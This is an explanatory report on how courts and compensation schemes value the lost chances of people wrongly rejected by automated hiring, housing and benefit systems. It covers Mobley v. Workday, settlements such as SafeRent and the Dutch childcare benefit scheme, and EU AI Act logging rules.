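All these awards rely on group figures, and American law is unsettled on when a court may use them in place of individual hearings. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women sought to sue together over pay and promotion. A lower court had approved a plan to try a sample of the claims, work out the share that succeeded and the average award, and apply the result to everyone else. The Supreme Court rejected this as "Trial by Formula" and held that Wal-Mart was entitled to show that it had a lawful reason for its decision about each woman.

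Five years later, in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Court upheld a verdict of about $2.9 million that relied on averages. Workers at an Iowa pork plant had sued for pay for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear. The company had not recorded that time, so an expert filmed workers and calculated averages. The Court asked whether each worker could have relied on the same evidence in an individual case. The women at Wal-Mart could not have, because they had different jobs under different managers.

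Neither decision has displaced the other, and the dispute has since shifted to group members who were not harmed. In 2021 the Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* that every member of a group must have suffered a concrete harm to recover damages. It did not decide whether a group case may proceed when some members were unharmed. The appeals courts were divided on that question, and the Court took it up in *Labcorp v. Davis* but dismissed the case in June 2025 without answering it.

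How well an award like Chicago's satisfies these rules depends on whether the harm is the lost job or the lost chance. If it is the lost job, only 111 of the 6,000 people were harmed. If it is the lost chance, all of them were harmed, and in a lottery they were harmed equally. The formula then gives each person's own loss, so the objection in *Dukes*, that an average pays some people for losses they never had, mostly no longer applies.

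Whether a claimant would have failed a later check and what they earned elsewhere are still individual questions. Two weeks before *Dukes*, Garaufis refused to use one figure for everyone's other earnings. Afterwards he kept the formula for the shares but appointed special masters, outside lawyers who act for the court, to examine each claimant's eligibility and earnings. Gottschall's single assumed wage for 6,000 people is more vulnerable to the reasoning in *Dukes*, although Chicago had asked for a sample, not 6,000 hearings.

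A faulty screening tool should pass the *Tyson* test more easily than Wal-Mart's managers would have, because the same software handled every application and Ana could use the re-runs and the results of similar interviewees if she sued alone. The argument is weaker for the interview stage. Under *Dukes*, an employer would probably still be entitled to try to show that a particular applicant lacked a licence the job required or had lied about a qualification.

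## What changes if the same tool rejected the person at many employers?

Job seekers often apply to several employers, and many employers buy their screening software from the same few companies. Suppose Ana applied for similar jobs at ten employers with the same CV, and the same tool misread the same date each time. Her chance at each would have been 7%, the cautious estimate for a round in which the tool misread 30 applications. Together, the ten lost chances are worth more than one lost chance but less than ten times as much.

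### How one fault reaches many employers

A recruiter who copies Ana's date wrongly affects one application, but software that misreads the layout of her CV will probably misread the same file wherever she sends it. A vendor may also reuse an applicant's results. For example, pymetrics scores applicants on how they play online games. According to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), it kept the game results for 330 days and applied them to any other job the person sought through its platform. The paper also found 42 models that different employers shared, so a rejection by one guaranteed a rejection by the other.

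Researchers studied nearly 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. On average, the software advised against 41.8% of applications, which usually meant that no recruiter considered them further. Of the people who applied for four positions, it rejected 10% for all four, whereas independent decisions at the average rate would have done so for about 3%. Of those who applied for ten, it rejected 4% for all ten, compared with about one in 6,000 if the decisions had been independent. That 4% is only about 20 people, but for every number of applications, the researchers found more people rejected every time than independent decisions would have produced.

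This does not prove that the software was wrong about them. Weak candidates would often fail everywhere even if every employer judged them separately, and the researchers had no independent measure of ability. They point out that rejections looked independent in an earlier experiment, in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. But the economists designed those applications to be about equally attractive, so there was little reason for the same ones to fail repeatedly.

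When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, every applicant passed at least 52. But a person who applied only to plausible jobs would have needed about 25 applications to get below a 0.1% risk of being rejected everywhere. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

Employers that buy from different vendors may still reject the same people. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked people at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals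 Homogeneous Outcomes*, had found that separate commercial systems often fail the same people, and that improving the systems mostly did not change this.

Applicants' age may matter too. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked ten language models to choose between pairs of invented candidates. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine models usually preferred the rival. The raw models excluded 5.6% of candidates, which rose to 17.3% after the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. The trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. Most of the overall increase came from the models agreeing more about qualifications, which employers would welcome. The rates may not carry over to commercial tools, because the models were small enough to run on one graphics chip and saw short profiles instead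 of full CVs.

### Does a shared tool leave more people without work?

In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in theory that employers who all use the same algorithm can end up with worse hires. In 2022 the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued that people are wronged when a shared algorithm shuts them out everywhere, even if they have nothing else in common.

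Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared tool changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. An applicant who comes second at one employer may come first at the next, because the winner has already taken a job. This is a good argument against banning shared tools, but it gives a vendor no defence against Ana, who lost her chances because of a misread date. Hedden and Raghavan also think a shared tool makes discrimination easier to detect. That would help claimants too, since one set of re-runs could cover every employer.

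### Ten applications and one job

If the ten employers would have decided independently, the chance that all of them would have turned Ana down is 0.93^10, or 48.4%. She therefore had a 51.6% chance of at least one offer, worth about $18,600. If instead either all ten would have made her an offer or none would, she had a 7% chance of any offer, worth $2,520.

Ten separate awards of $2,520 would total $25,200, which would be right only if an offer from one employer ruled out an offer from any other. Ten 7% chances add up to 0.7 offers on average, but that average counts every offer in the cases where she would have received more than one, and she could hold only one such job.

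The real figure depends on which stage of hiring the employers share. Ana's 7% chance at each employer is an 80% chance of passing the tool with the right date, multiplied by about an 8.75% chance of an offer after that. Suppose one result from the tool counts for all ten employers, but their interviewers decide independently. If she passes, she has about a 60% chance of at least one offer, so her overall chance is 80% of 60%, or 48%, worth about $17,300. Sharing the tool's result makes little difference here because she would probably have passed. If she had only a 20% chance of passing and a 35% chance of an offer after that, each application would still have a 7% chance, but her chance of at least one offer from all ten would be just under 20%, worth about $7,100.

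The $2,520 figure is probably too low even if all the interviewers rank applicants identically. If the same people apply to all ten employers, the top five fill the first employer's posts and the next five fill the second's, so Ana could rank sixth and still get a job. An expert could estimate her chances from the vendor's records by finding people with similar scores who applied to about ten of its customers and counting how many received at least one offer.

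Combining the applications can also change the result under the ordinary all-or-nothing rule. If Ana sues the vendor for all ten rejections, her 51.6% chance means she would probably have got a job, so she could recover the whole $36,000. With nine applications, her chance is 48% and she would recover nothing. A court that paid in proportion to the chance would award about $17,300 for nine applications and $18,600 for ten, which is more sensible.

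### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley's case against Workday is the main legal test of a claim that one vendor's software kept rejecting the same person. Mobley complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in June 2021 and sued in February 2023, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability, and says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software and was rejected for all of them. Workday disputes the claims, and no court has found that it discriminated against anyone. Mobley is suing Workday as the employers' "agent", not as an employer, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains.

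In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over and invite them to join the age claim. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the group covers people who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom its software had not recommended. Lin defined that last condition in three parts:

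1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
2. The result was not a recommendation to hire.
3. The employer received that result, or the software rejected the applicant automatically.

Mobley had to meet only a low standard at this stage, close to plausibility. Workday objected that the applicants had different qualifications and different rejection rates. Lin replied that they had the same alleged injury, because the software made them all compete on "unequal footing". Her reasoning is close to the view that a lost chance is itself the harm. She excluded people whom the software had sorted using only the employer's own criteria, since Workday would then be doing no more than a spreadsheet.

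Workday tried and failed to shrink the group in July 2025, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. By November 2026, more than 15,000 people had opted in. In September, Black applicants in the case asked to bring their own class action, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

On 10 November Workday asked Lin to refuse the class action and to break up the age group, so that its members would have to sue individually. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that its customers decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. Workday also says the applicants' expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on causation. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

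### What each applicant would have to show

If the group survives and wins, Lin's order suggests that the court could then decide damages person by person. Each applicant would first need evidence that an AI feature handled their application and that the result was poor enough to count as not being recommended. The second point may be hard to settle, because one tool rates candidates as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and Lin left open whether a rating below "strong" is poor enough.

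Lin also accepted that qualifications could matter at this stage, though not for joining the group. Someone without a required licence competed on unequal footing but lost no chance of the job. A qualified applicant would still need an estimate of their chance at each employer, a way to combine those chances, and a record of their other earnings. If the court followed the *Teamsters* presumption, Workday might have to disprove some of this. An equal share for everyone, as in Chicago, would fit badly because some people applied hundreds of times and others may have applied only once.

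A long run of rejections proves little by itself. At the 0.5% hiring rate that Gem reports, someone who applies for 100 jobs has about a 61% chance of not being hired, even if every decision is fair and independent. Getting no interviews from 100 applications would be stronger evidence, since this would happen less than 1% of the time at the 4.7% interview rate Perry found for business roles. But an applicant who often applied for unsuitable jobs could also get no interviews.

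Workday says the applicants' declarations describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is the right kind of comparison, but employers reject most applicants anyway, so a list of rejections can't reveal a moderate effect. The court would need to compare interview rates for similar applicants at the two groups of employers. Workday's bias tests might have helped, but according to Law360, a judge ruled in 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects them.

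### When the tool also blocked the alternatives

Ana's $36,000 already includes a deduction for other earnings. If the post paid $52,000 a year and she could normally expect to earn $40,000 elsewhere, she lost $12,000 a year for three years. That deduction makes sense if one employer's tool failed and other jobs were open to her. But if the same tool also screened applicants for the $40,000 jobs and misread her date there too, she might have had to take work at $30,000. In that case, a court that still deducted $40,000 would be subtracting $10,000 a year that the fault prevented her from earning.

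A better method is to compare her total earnings with and without the fault. Without it, she would have had a 51.6% chance of earning $52,000 a year and would otherwise have earned $40,000, for an average of about $46,200. She actually earned $30,000, so the loss is about $16,200 a year, or $48,600 over three years instead of $18,600. To prove the extra $30,000 in losses, she would need to show that the same fault also cost her the $40,000 jobs.

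A shared tool also weakens the argument that a claimant should have looked harder for work, because extra applications are less likely to help. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, making 30 applications instead of one multiplied a person's chance of a job by about seven when employers ranked people at random, but only doubled it when they all used the same language model. An employer should not be able to blame Ana for stopping after ten applications if the tool would have misread the next 20.

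### Dividing the bill

Suppose Ana's award is the $18,600 from the independent case, without the extra loss on the $40,000 jobs. If we use the but-for test to calculate each employer's share, the total depends on what we assume the other nine employers did. If they all rejected her, each employer's mistake deprived her of a 7% chance, and ten shares of $2,520 come to $25,200. If the other nine had used a working tool, the tenth employer's mistake would have reduced her chance of a job by only 3.6 percentage points, because she might already have had an offer. Ten shares would then come to about $13,100. The simplest solution is to fix the total first and then divide it in proportion to the chance lost at each employer, which is $1,860 each here.

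If the vendor's software caused the fault, the vendor should normally pay most of the total. It can correct the parser once for all its customers, while an employer facing a claim for $1,860 has little reason to investigate. Few applicants would bring ten claims of that size. But if vendors paid for everything, employers would have less reason to test a tool before using it, or to stop using it after complaints. An employer should therefore pay its own share if it knew about the fault and did nothing. If three of the ten had known, they would pay about $5,600 between them and the vendor would pay the other $13,000. An employer that set an unlawful criterion itself should pay for the whole of the resulting loss. This fits Lin's comparison with a spreadsheet.

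This division should not delay Ana's payment. Since October 2026 a Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. A rule like that stops an employer from telling the applicant to sue the vendor instead. The companies can still settle who finally pays through their contracts or a separate lawsuit. Anything Ana receives from one of them for this loss should reduce what she can collect from the others.

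## What have people shut out by automated systems been paid?

Ana's $18,600 is based on an estimate of her chance of getting a job, but none of the best-known payments to people shut out by automated systems was calculated that way. In the hiring and housing cases, lawyers negotiated a total and then divided it among the claimants. In the benefit cases, the government could usually look up how much it had taken.

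### Jobs and homes

iTutorGroup, which sells online lessons to students in China, used to hire thousands of tutors in the United States each year. According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), its application software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. HR Dive describes an example from the agency's complaint. A woman applied with her real date of birth and got an immediate rejection. About a day later she sent the same details with a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview.

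Lawyers disagree about whether this was an AI case. *EEOC Settles Its First Discrimination Lawsuit Involving Artificial Intelligence Hiring Software* (Karasik, Maatman and Schaller, 2023) treats it as one, but the law firm Seyfarth points out that the complaint described only a fixed rule about birth dates. The rule's simplicity helped the applicants because it made a single retry strong evidence.

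The company denied the allegations but agreed in August 2023 to pay $365,000 to about 200 people who had applied in March and April 2020, an average of $1,825 each. The EEOC had sought back pay for 200 applicants it considered qualified, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *US EEOC's first settlement in AI hiring discrimination*. The reported terms don't estimate how many of them the company would have hired. The settlement paid $1,825 per lost job if the company would have hired them all, and $3,650 if it would have hired half. A company that recruits thousands of tutors a year may take almost everyone suitable, so these applicants may have had a much higher chance of being hired than Ana did.

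The settlement also required iTutorGroup to invite the rejected applicants to apply again, as Greenberg Traurig's *EEOC Secures First Workplace Artificial Intelligence Settlement* explains. Such an invitation could restore the lost chance, which would make valuing it less important. This invitation was of little use because, according to the EEOC (2025), the company had stopped hiring tutors in the United States.

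The main housing case concerns SafeRent Solutions, which sells landlords a score for each rental applicant. ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement* reports that Mary Louis, a Black woman, received an email saying a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy. The score ignored housing vouchers, and landlords could not adjust it. Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented the applicants, says public housing authorities pay on average more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. At that rate, the authority would pay more than $1,460 of a $2,000 monthly rent, and the tenant's past debts don't help predict whether it will.

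SafeRent maintained that its scores were lawful but agreed to pay $2.275 million and withdraw parts of its product. The *SafeRent Final Approval Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2024) covers, among others, voucher holders in the state whom landlords had refused since May 2021 because of their score. ClaimDepot's *SafeRent Solutions $2,275,000 Fair Housing Settlement* lists deductions of up to $1.1 million for lawyers, up to $135,000 for administration and up to $10,000 for each of the two lead plaintiffs. After the maximum deductions, a little over $1 million remains for everyone who filed a valid claim, or about $2,000 each if there are 500 valid claims and about $1,000 each if there are 1,000.

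A claimant's share therefore depends on how many other people claim. Chicago's equal shares of about $5,000 were at least based on an agreed count of lost jobs, but the SafeRent terms contain no count of lost flats. To estimate that number, an expert would have had to work out which applicants would have passed if the score had taken their vouchers into account, and then how often the landlord would have chosen them over other households.

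### Michigan's fraud accusations

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's $52 million computer system, MiDAS, accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. According to Bridge Michigan (2024), the state later acknowledged that nobody had checked the system's findings and that the system had automatically imposed large fines. The state seized tax refunds and wages to collect the money.

Michigan settled for $20 million, and a court gave final approval in January 2024. The settlement divides the money into economic payments and hardship payments (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). When the two sides reached the deal, a lawyer for the claimants said the sum accounted for what they had lost (Michigan Attorney General, 2022). The judge called the settlement "a 100 percent settlement or better" for the people the lawyers were able to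 represent.

The settlement covered only a small part of the people accused. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court had limited the case to people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015. MIRS, a Michigan news service, reports that the agency initially estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected, but only 8,205 were eligible and 3,206 filed claims. The average is about $6,200 per claimant before lawyers' fees. Some of the 40,000 may have lost no money. But a person whose tax refund the state seized a month before the cut-off lost an equally definite sum and got nothing from this settlement.

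A later $55 million settlement in Michigan covers people from whom the unemployment agency collected money between March 2020 and April 2024 without letting them appeal properly. According to Top Class Actions, each person's share depends on how much the agency wrongly collected from them, and people can get more if they have documents showing that they also went through a bankruptcy, eviction or repossession, or had mental health treatment. This formula would suit automated errors well, although the fault in this case was the missing appeal rather than an accusation made by a program. Michigan News Source reports that the agency had already turned over $45 million to claimants during the case.

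### The Dutch flat payment

The largest compensation scheme by far is in the Netherlands, where the tax authority wrongly stopped many families' childcare benefit or demanded it back. A risk-scoring program helped choose which claims to check, but officials did much of the damage afterwards. The criteria for recognising a parent as a victim include stopping the benefit without looking at the individual case, demanding too many documents, and cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

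Parents whom the government recognises as victims receive at least €30,000 under the Catshuis scheme. By the end of 2025, the government had recognised 43,753 victims and paid them more than €1.7 billion, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to the lower house of parliament. About 60% received exactly €30,000 and the rest received more after a full assessment, so the average was about €40,400. Nearly 1,900 parents received more than €90,000.

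Parents can also claim for further damage, such as lost income or a lost home. In September 2026 they had two main routes. Most chose a foundation called SGH, which listens to their story and then decides the amount of damage. The other, an online service called MijnHerstel, uses fixed sums for different kinds of harm. A third route, which opened late that month, calculates each parent's loss individually.

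| Case | People paid | Total | Average per person | What the sum depended on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iTutorGroup | About 200 rejected applicants | $365,000 | $1,825 | Negotiation |
| SafeRent | Applicants with valid claims | $2.275 million, about $1 million of it for claimants | Varies with the number of claims | Negotiation, then the number of claims |
| MiDAS | 3,206 claimants | $20 million | About $6,200 before fees | Money lost and hardship |
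| Dutch childcare benefit | 43,753 parents | Over €1.7 billion | About €40,400 | €30,000 minimum, more after full assessment |

### What was certain and what was not

The benefit cases involved entitlements, so there was no chance to value, and the agency's own accounts show what it took.

The harder arguments are about losses that may exceed the fixed sums. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) lists the main kinds: medical costs, lost income, the loss of a home or possessions, business losses and the cost of replacement childcare. Any of these might have happened anyway, so a family that lost its home might have lost it without the benefit decision. In the individual route, the parent has to make a plausible case that the decision caused the loss and that the loss was as large as claimed. A parent who cannot show the cause gets no extra money for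 that loss, much as Ana gets nothing under the usual rule.

Courts are still deciding how far these consequences extend. In a judgment published on 25 November 2026, the Hague district court held the state liable for harm to an affected parent's children. In response, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) questioned the government on behalf of three parties in parliament, in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. A child's claim may involve lost schooling or a lost career, and its value would be at least as uncertain as that of Ana's claim.

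In the hiring and housing cases, even the main loss is uncertain, because nobody can check whether a rejected tutor would have got the job or whether Louis would have got the flat. The settlements paid people without measuring those chances, so they are poor evidence of what a lost chance is worth. A payment of $1,825 could be generous to an applicant who had a 2% chance of being hired, but a small fraction of what an almost certain hire lost.

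### The case for paying everyone the same

Flat payments are quick and cheap, and victims don't have to prove their losses. Dutch parents who passed a short first check could receive €30,000 without calculating what they had lost, and 3,337 of them took the money and asked for no further assessment. After waiting years for the state to admit a mistake, parents may have valued a prompt payment more than an accurate one.

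The individual route has been slow. The Dutch government concluded that the official damage commission would need at least another ten to twenty years to clear its queue, so it steered parents towards the other routes. More than 20,000 parents had claimed for further damage by June 2026. According to Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026), a summary of two rulings from the country's highest administrative court, about 16,000 were still waiting for a decision, and the agency was working on only 2,770 of the claims in mid-August.

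By the end of 2025, judges had ordered the agency 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines. In December 2026 the administrative court confirmed that the agency does not have to pay penalties for late decisions on these claims until June 2027, because the penalties were not speeding up its decisions. The court also said that nobody could set a realistic deadline.

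MijnHerstel, the fixed-sum route, can make an offer within a month, while SGH takes about three, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). SGH was settling about 300 claims a month but needed to settle 675 to meet the government's target of the end of 2027. Even so, four out of five parents chose SGH, perhaps because some want to be heard and others expect more money.

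Assessing each case individually did not produce consistent sums either. Payments through SGH averaged €72,937, compared with €26,000 through the damage commission, according to a parliamentary document on Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site. The two routes attract different parents, but the government attributed part of the gap to different approaches to causation. The same parent might well get a very different sum depending on the route, which weakens the argument that individual assessment is slow but accurate.

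### What flat sums get wrong

A flat sum gives people with strong and weak claims the same amount, and a high one rewards people for passing the eligibility check. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received €30,000 or more (summarised in Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026). If that is right, at least €600 million, or about a third of the compensation, went to people who were not victims.

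Sandra Palmen, the junior minister in charge, called the report incorrect and incomplete. Her ministry's mailing records show that officials sent a letter, but not whether or how the parent replied. She said that finding out who was wrongly included would mean repeating every assessment, which she refused to do. Without that, nobody can check the figure of 20,000. When a member of parliament asked how often the compensation exceeded the real loss, the government gave only the average payment.

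Quick checks also miss real victims. The full assessment recognised 14,805 parents who had failed the quick first check, and a scheme that used only that check would have paid them nothing.

Combining a flat minimum with individual top-ups raises the total cost. Suppose one parent lost €5,000 and another lost €55,000. Paying each a flat €30,000 comes to €60,000, which matches their combined loss but gives one parent too much and the other too little. If the second parent can claim the full loss instead, the total rises to €85,000. The total rises in the same way when courts pay a percentage for weak claims but the full amount for strong ones. The Dutch government has since reduced this effect for further damage. Its fixed sums now take account of how much a parent had to repay and for how long, according to the Tweede Kamer.

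Flat sums need not weaken deterrence, because a company that pays each person the average loss pays the same total as it would with individual awards. But the published terms in the iTutorGroup and SafeRent cases don't include an average loss, so nobody can tell whether the payments covered the harm.

Screening software makes a compromise possible, because re-running it can show who in a group was wrongly denied an interview. Suppose a tool misreads dates for 200 people over many hiring rounds, and re-runs show that 40 of them would have reached an interview. If each of the 40 had a 10% chance of a post worth $36,000, their lost chances were worth $144,000 in total. Splitting that equally among all 200 people would give them $720 each. Paying only the 40 would give them $3,600 each, at the same cost to the employer. None of the 40 would have to prove how well they would have done at the interview.

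## Which records would an estimate need, and do present laws require them?

An expert can re-run the tool to find out who would have reached an interview, but only if somebody kept its inputs. Ana's estimate uses three numbers: an 80% chance of passing the tool, a 15% chance of getting the post after that, and a final 7% chance once the expert allows for other people affected by the same fault. Each number requires different records. The employer, the software vendor and the model's host may each hold some of them, and may delete them at different times.

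### What each number needs

With complete records, Ana's chance is 12%, worth $4,320. Adjusting for the fixed number of places lowers it to 7%, worth about $2,510. The table lists the records an expert needs and what happens to the estimate if one is missing. Its figures are before the adjustment, except in the row for the whole pool.

| Record | What the expert uses it for | Ana's estimate without it |
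|---|---|---|
| Application as received, and as the software read it | Showing the fault and re-running the decision | Possibly no claim at all |
| Model version, prompt and settings | The 80% | Anywhere from 1.5% to 15% ($540 to $5,400) |
| Scores, cut-off and rank | Checking whether a corrected score makes the top 50 | The same range |
| Human overrides | Checking whether a pass led to an interview | 12% when the truth may be 9% ($3,240) |
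| Later results of the people let through | The 15% | 8% ($2,880), from the average interviewee |
| The whole pool | The 7% | Anywhere from 3.5% to 12% ($1,270 to $4,320) |
| Probability of any random choice | Estimating how rejected people would have done | A misleading average |
| Group data, held separately | Finding discrimination | No change for a misread date |

An estimate needs both Ana's CV and the version the software extracted from it, because the misread date appears only in the extracted version. She probably still has the CV, but only the employer or its vendor can have the extracted version.

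Without the exact model and its instructions, the expert can't measure the 80%. The tool passed 50 of 500 applicants, so an average applicant had a 10% chance of an interview, and 10% of 15% is 1.5%. If Ana was certain to pass, her chance was 15%. Nothing else in the file narrows the range of 1.5% to 15% much, unless the pool contains people who closely resemble her.

The expert needs other applicants' scores to see where a corrected score would rank. The score of the applicant who came 50th and the rule for breaking ties are enough to judge Ana alone, but judging everyone with a misread date requires all 500 scores.

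Recruiters sometimes reject people the tool passed or advance people it rejected. If they usually rejected a quarter of those it passed, Ana's chance of an interview was 60% rather than 80%, and her award falls to $3,240. The 15% comes from 200 past interviewees with scores like hers, so calculating it requires their scores and their results. If the vendor holds the scores and the employer holds the results, the two files also need a common applicant number.

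The pool matters because the adjustment depends on how many people the fault affected. Ana's chance is 12% if it affected only her, 7% if it affected 30 people, and 3.5% if it affected 100 people with chances like hers. An employer that deleted the other 499 applications could claim that the fault affected 100 people, and Ana could claim that it affected only her. Even if the number were settled at 30, her chance could be 7% or 9.7%, depending on how the weakest of the 50 interviewees did.

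Group data, such as applicants' sex, matters if the tool took ten points off women's scores, but not if it misread a date. An expert can find the deduction by testing the model while it still runs. Once the model is gone, the expert has to compare men and women with similar applications, which requires knowing each applicant's sex. An employer can store this information apart from the applications so that neither the tool nor the recruiters see it.

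A decision log is the stored record of one decision's inputs, model version, score, threshold and outcome. A log of only the final results would support almost none of the figures above.

### Recording the odds at the time

Companies that recommend news, products or advertisements already keep the least familiar item in the table, the probability, or propensity, of a random choice. Logging it works like this:

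1. A visitor arrives, and the system gives each item a probability of being shown.
2. The system draws one item at random according to those probabilities.
3. It stores what it knew about the visitor, which item it showed and the probability of that choice.
4. It adds the result, such as a click or a purchase.

If a system records the probability of each choice, engineers can use inverse-propensity weighting to estimate how a different system would have performed without trying it on anyone. Yahoo's researchers did this with randomly chosen news stories around 2010. The Japanese fashion retailer ZOZO has published more than 26 million records of its recommendations, each with the probability that the system would choose that item.

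The same practice would suit an employer that holds an interview lottery for the people its tool rejects. Suppose Ana's employer runs a 2% lottery for 20 rounds. It interviews 1,000 people whom the tool passed and hires 91, or about 9%. It also interviews 180 people from the lottery and hires nine, or 5%. If nobody recorded which interviews came from the lottery, an expert would see only 100 hires from 1,180 interviews, or 8.5%. Using that rate for people the tool had rightly ranked low would overstate their chances by about 70%.

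The system has to store the probability when it makes the choice, because it depends on the model and the other candidates at that moment. That figure must also reflect the final outcome. If a recruiter can remove people after the draw, the stored 2% is wrong for anyone the recruiter tends to remove. Websites have the same problem when a later filter drops out-of-stock items.

Hiring is also harder than online recommendation because a decision can take months, whereas a click comes within seconds, and a poor recommendation does a shopper very little harm. A tool that always passes the top 50 makes no random choices to log. A language model's scores for the same application can vary, but its output doesn't include the probability of each score, so the employer would have to score each application several times and store all the scores. Even ten scores would give only a rough probability, though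 they would show which applicants were near the cut-off.

### When the model no longer exists

An employer that uses a language model over the internet usually has no copy of it. The company hosting the model releases new versions and eventually switches off the old ones. By the time Ana sues, her expert may have a complete log but be unable to run the model. The log may not identify the version used, because some employers request the model by a general name that always points to the newest version.

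Hosts can keep old models without offering them to customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in November 2025 that for as long as it exists, it will preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so re-running an old model should be possible in principle. But the promise does not give courts or experts access, and a re-run would also need the vendor's prompt and the software around the model.

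A newer model is a poor substitute for the retired one, since equally accurate models often disagree about the same person. Other applicants' logs may give a better estimate. Suppose 60 earlier applicants had eight years' experience and otherwise resembled Ana, and the old version passed 42 of them. Her estimated chance of passing would then be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 80%. This method works only if the software read those 60 applicants' dates correctly, and people may disagree about which applicants resembled Ana. But it has the advantage of using the retired model's actual decisions.

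Employers that run their own copy of a downloadable model have an easier job, because they can save the file with the log.

### The EU's rules on logs

The EU's AI Act treats software that screens job applicants, scores people for credit or assesses claims for public benefits as high-risk. It has no separate high-risk category for private landlords' screening software, though a credit score that a landlord uses may count as high-risk.

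Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's guidance page *Article 12*, these logs should help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the organisation using it monitor its operation. Compensating people the system rejected is not among these purposes.

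The article sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance from features such as their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. For hiring software, the provider decides what counts as a relevant event. A similar list for hiring would cover two of the records Ana needs, the input and the human check.

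Providers and the organisations that use their systems must both keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, though other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. The duty covers only logs under their control, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26* set out. Ana's employer might therefore hold no logs if they are all on the vendor's servers, and a company that only hosts the underlying model might have no duty under these articles. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, but that documentation describes the system in general, not its decisions about particular people.

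None of these duties apply yet to hiring software. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. For AI inside regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready on time.

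The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. A high-risk system on the market before the new date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that sold one copy of a product before December 2027 can keep selling the same type and model without new obligations. As worded, the exemption also covers employers who use the product. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make systems intended for their use comply. Vendors update hiring software often, so many products may eventually lose the exemption, but somebody will have to decide which updates are significant.

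The technical details will come from standards. The main one on logging is *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft from the European standards body CEN. It went out for comment in May 2026, and CEN expects to publish it in May 2027. Once the EU formally adopts a standard like this, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the law. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, noted in June that the draft and a related international standard had both reached new stages, but neither was final.

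Under the draft's definition of traceability, logs should let regulators and providers check that the system worked like the version on sale and within its intended purpose. A system could pass that check while misreading Ana's date, and its logs might not show the misreading.

One provision could help her considerably. The provider must assess whether any identified hazard could cause irreversible harm, and if so, the logs must last until somebody can identify the harm and its cause. The draft defines harm to include economic interference with fundamental rights, even if the person affected doesn't know about it. There is a good argument that a lost place is irreversible, since a job that went to someone else is hard to give back. But the provider makes the assessment, and it could decide that the harm is reversible because a rejected applicant can apply elsewhere.

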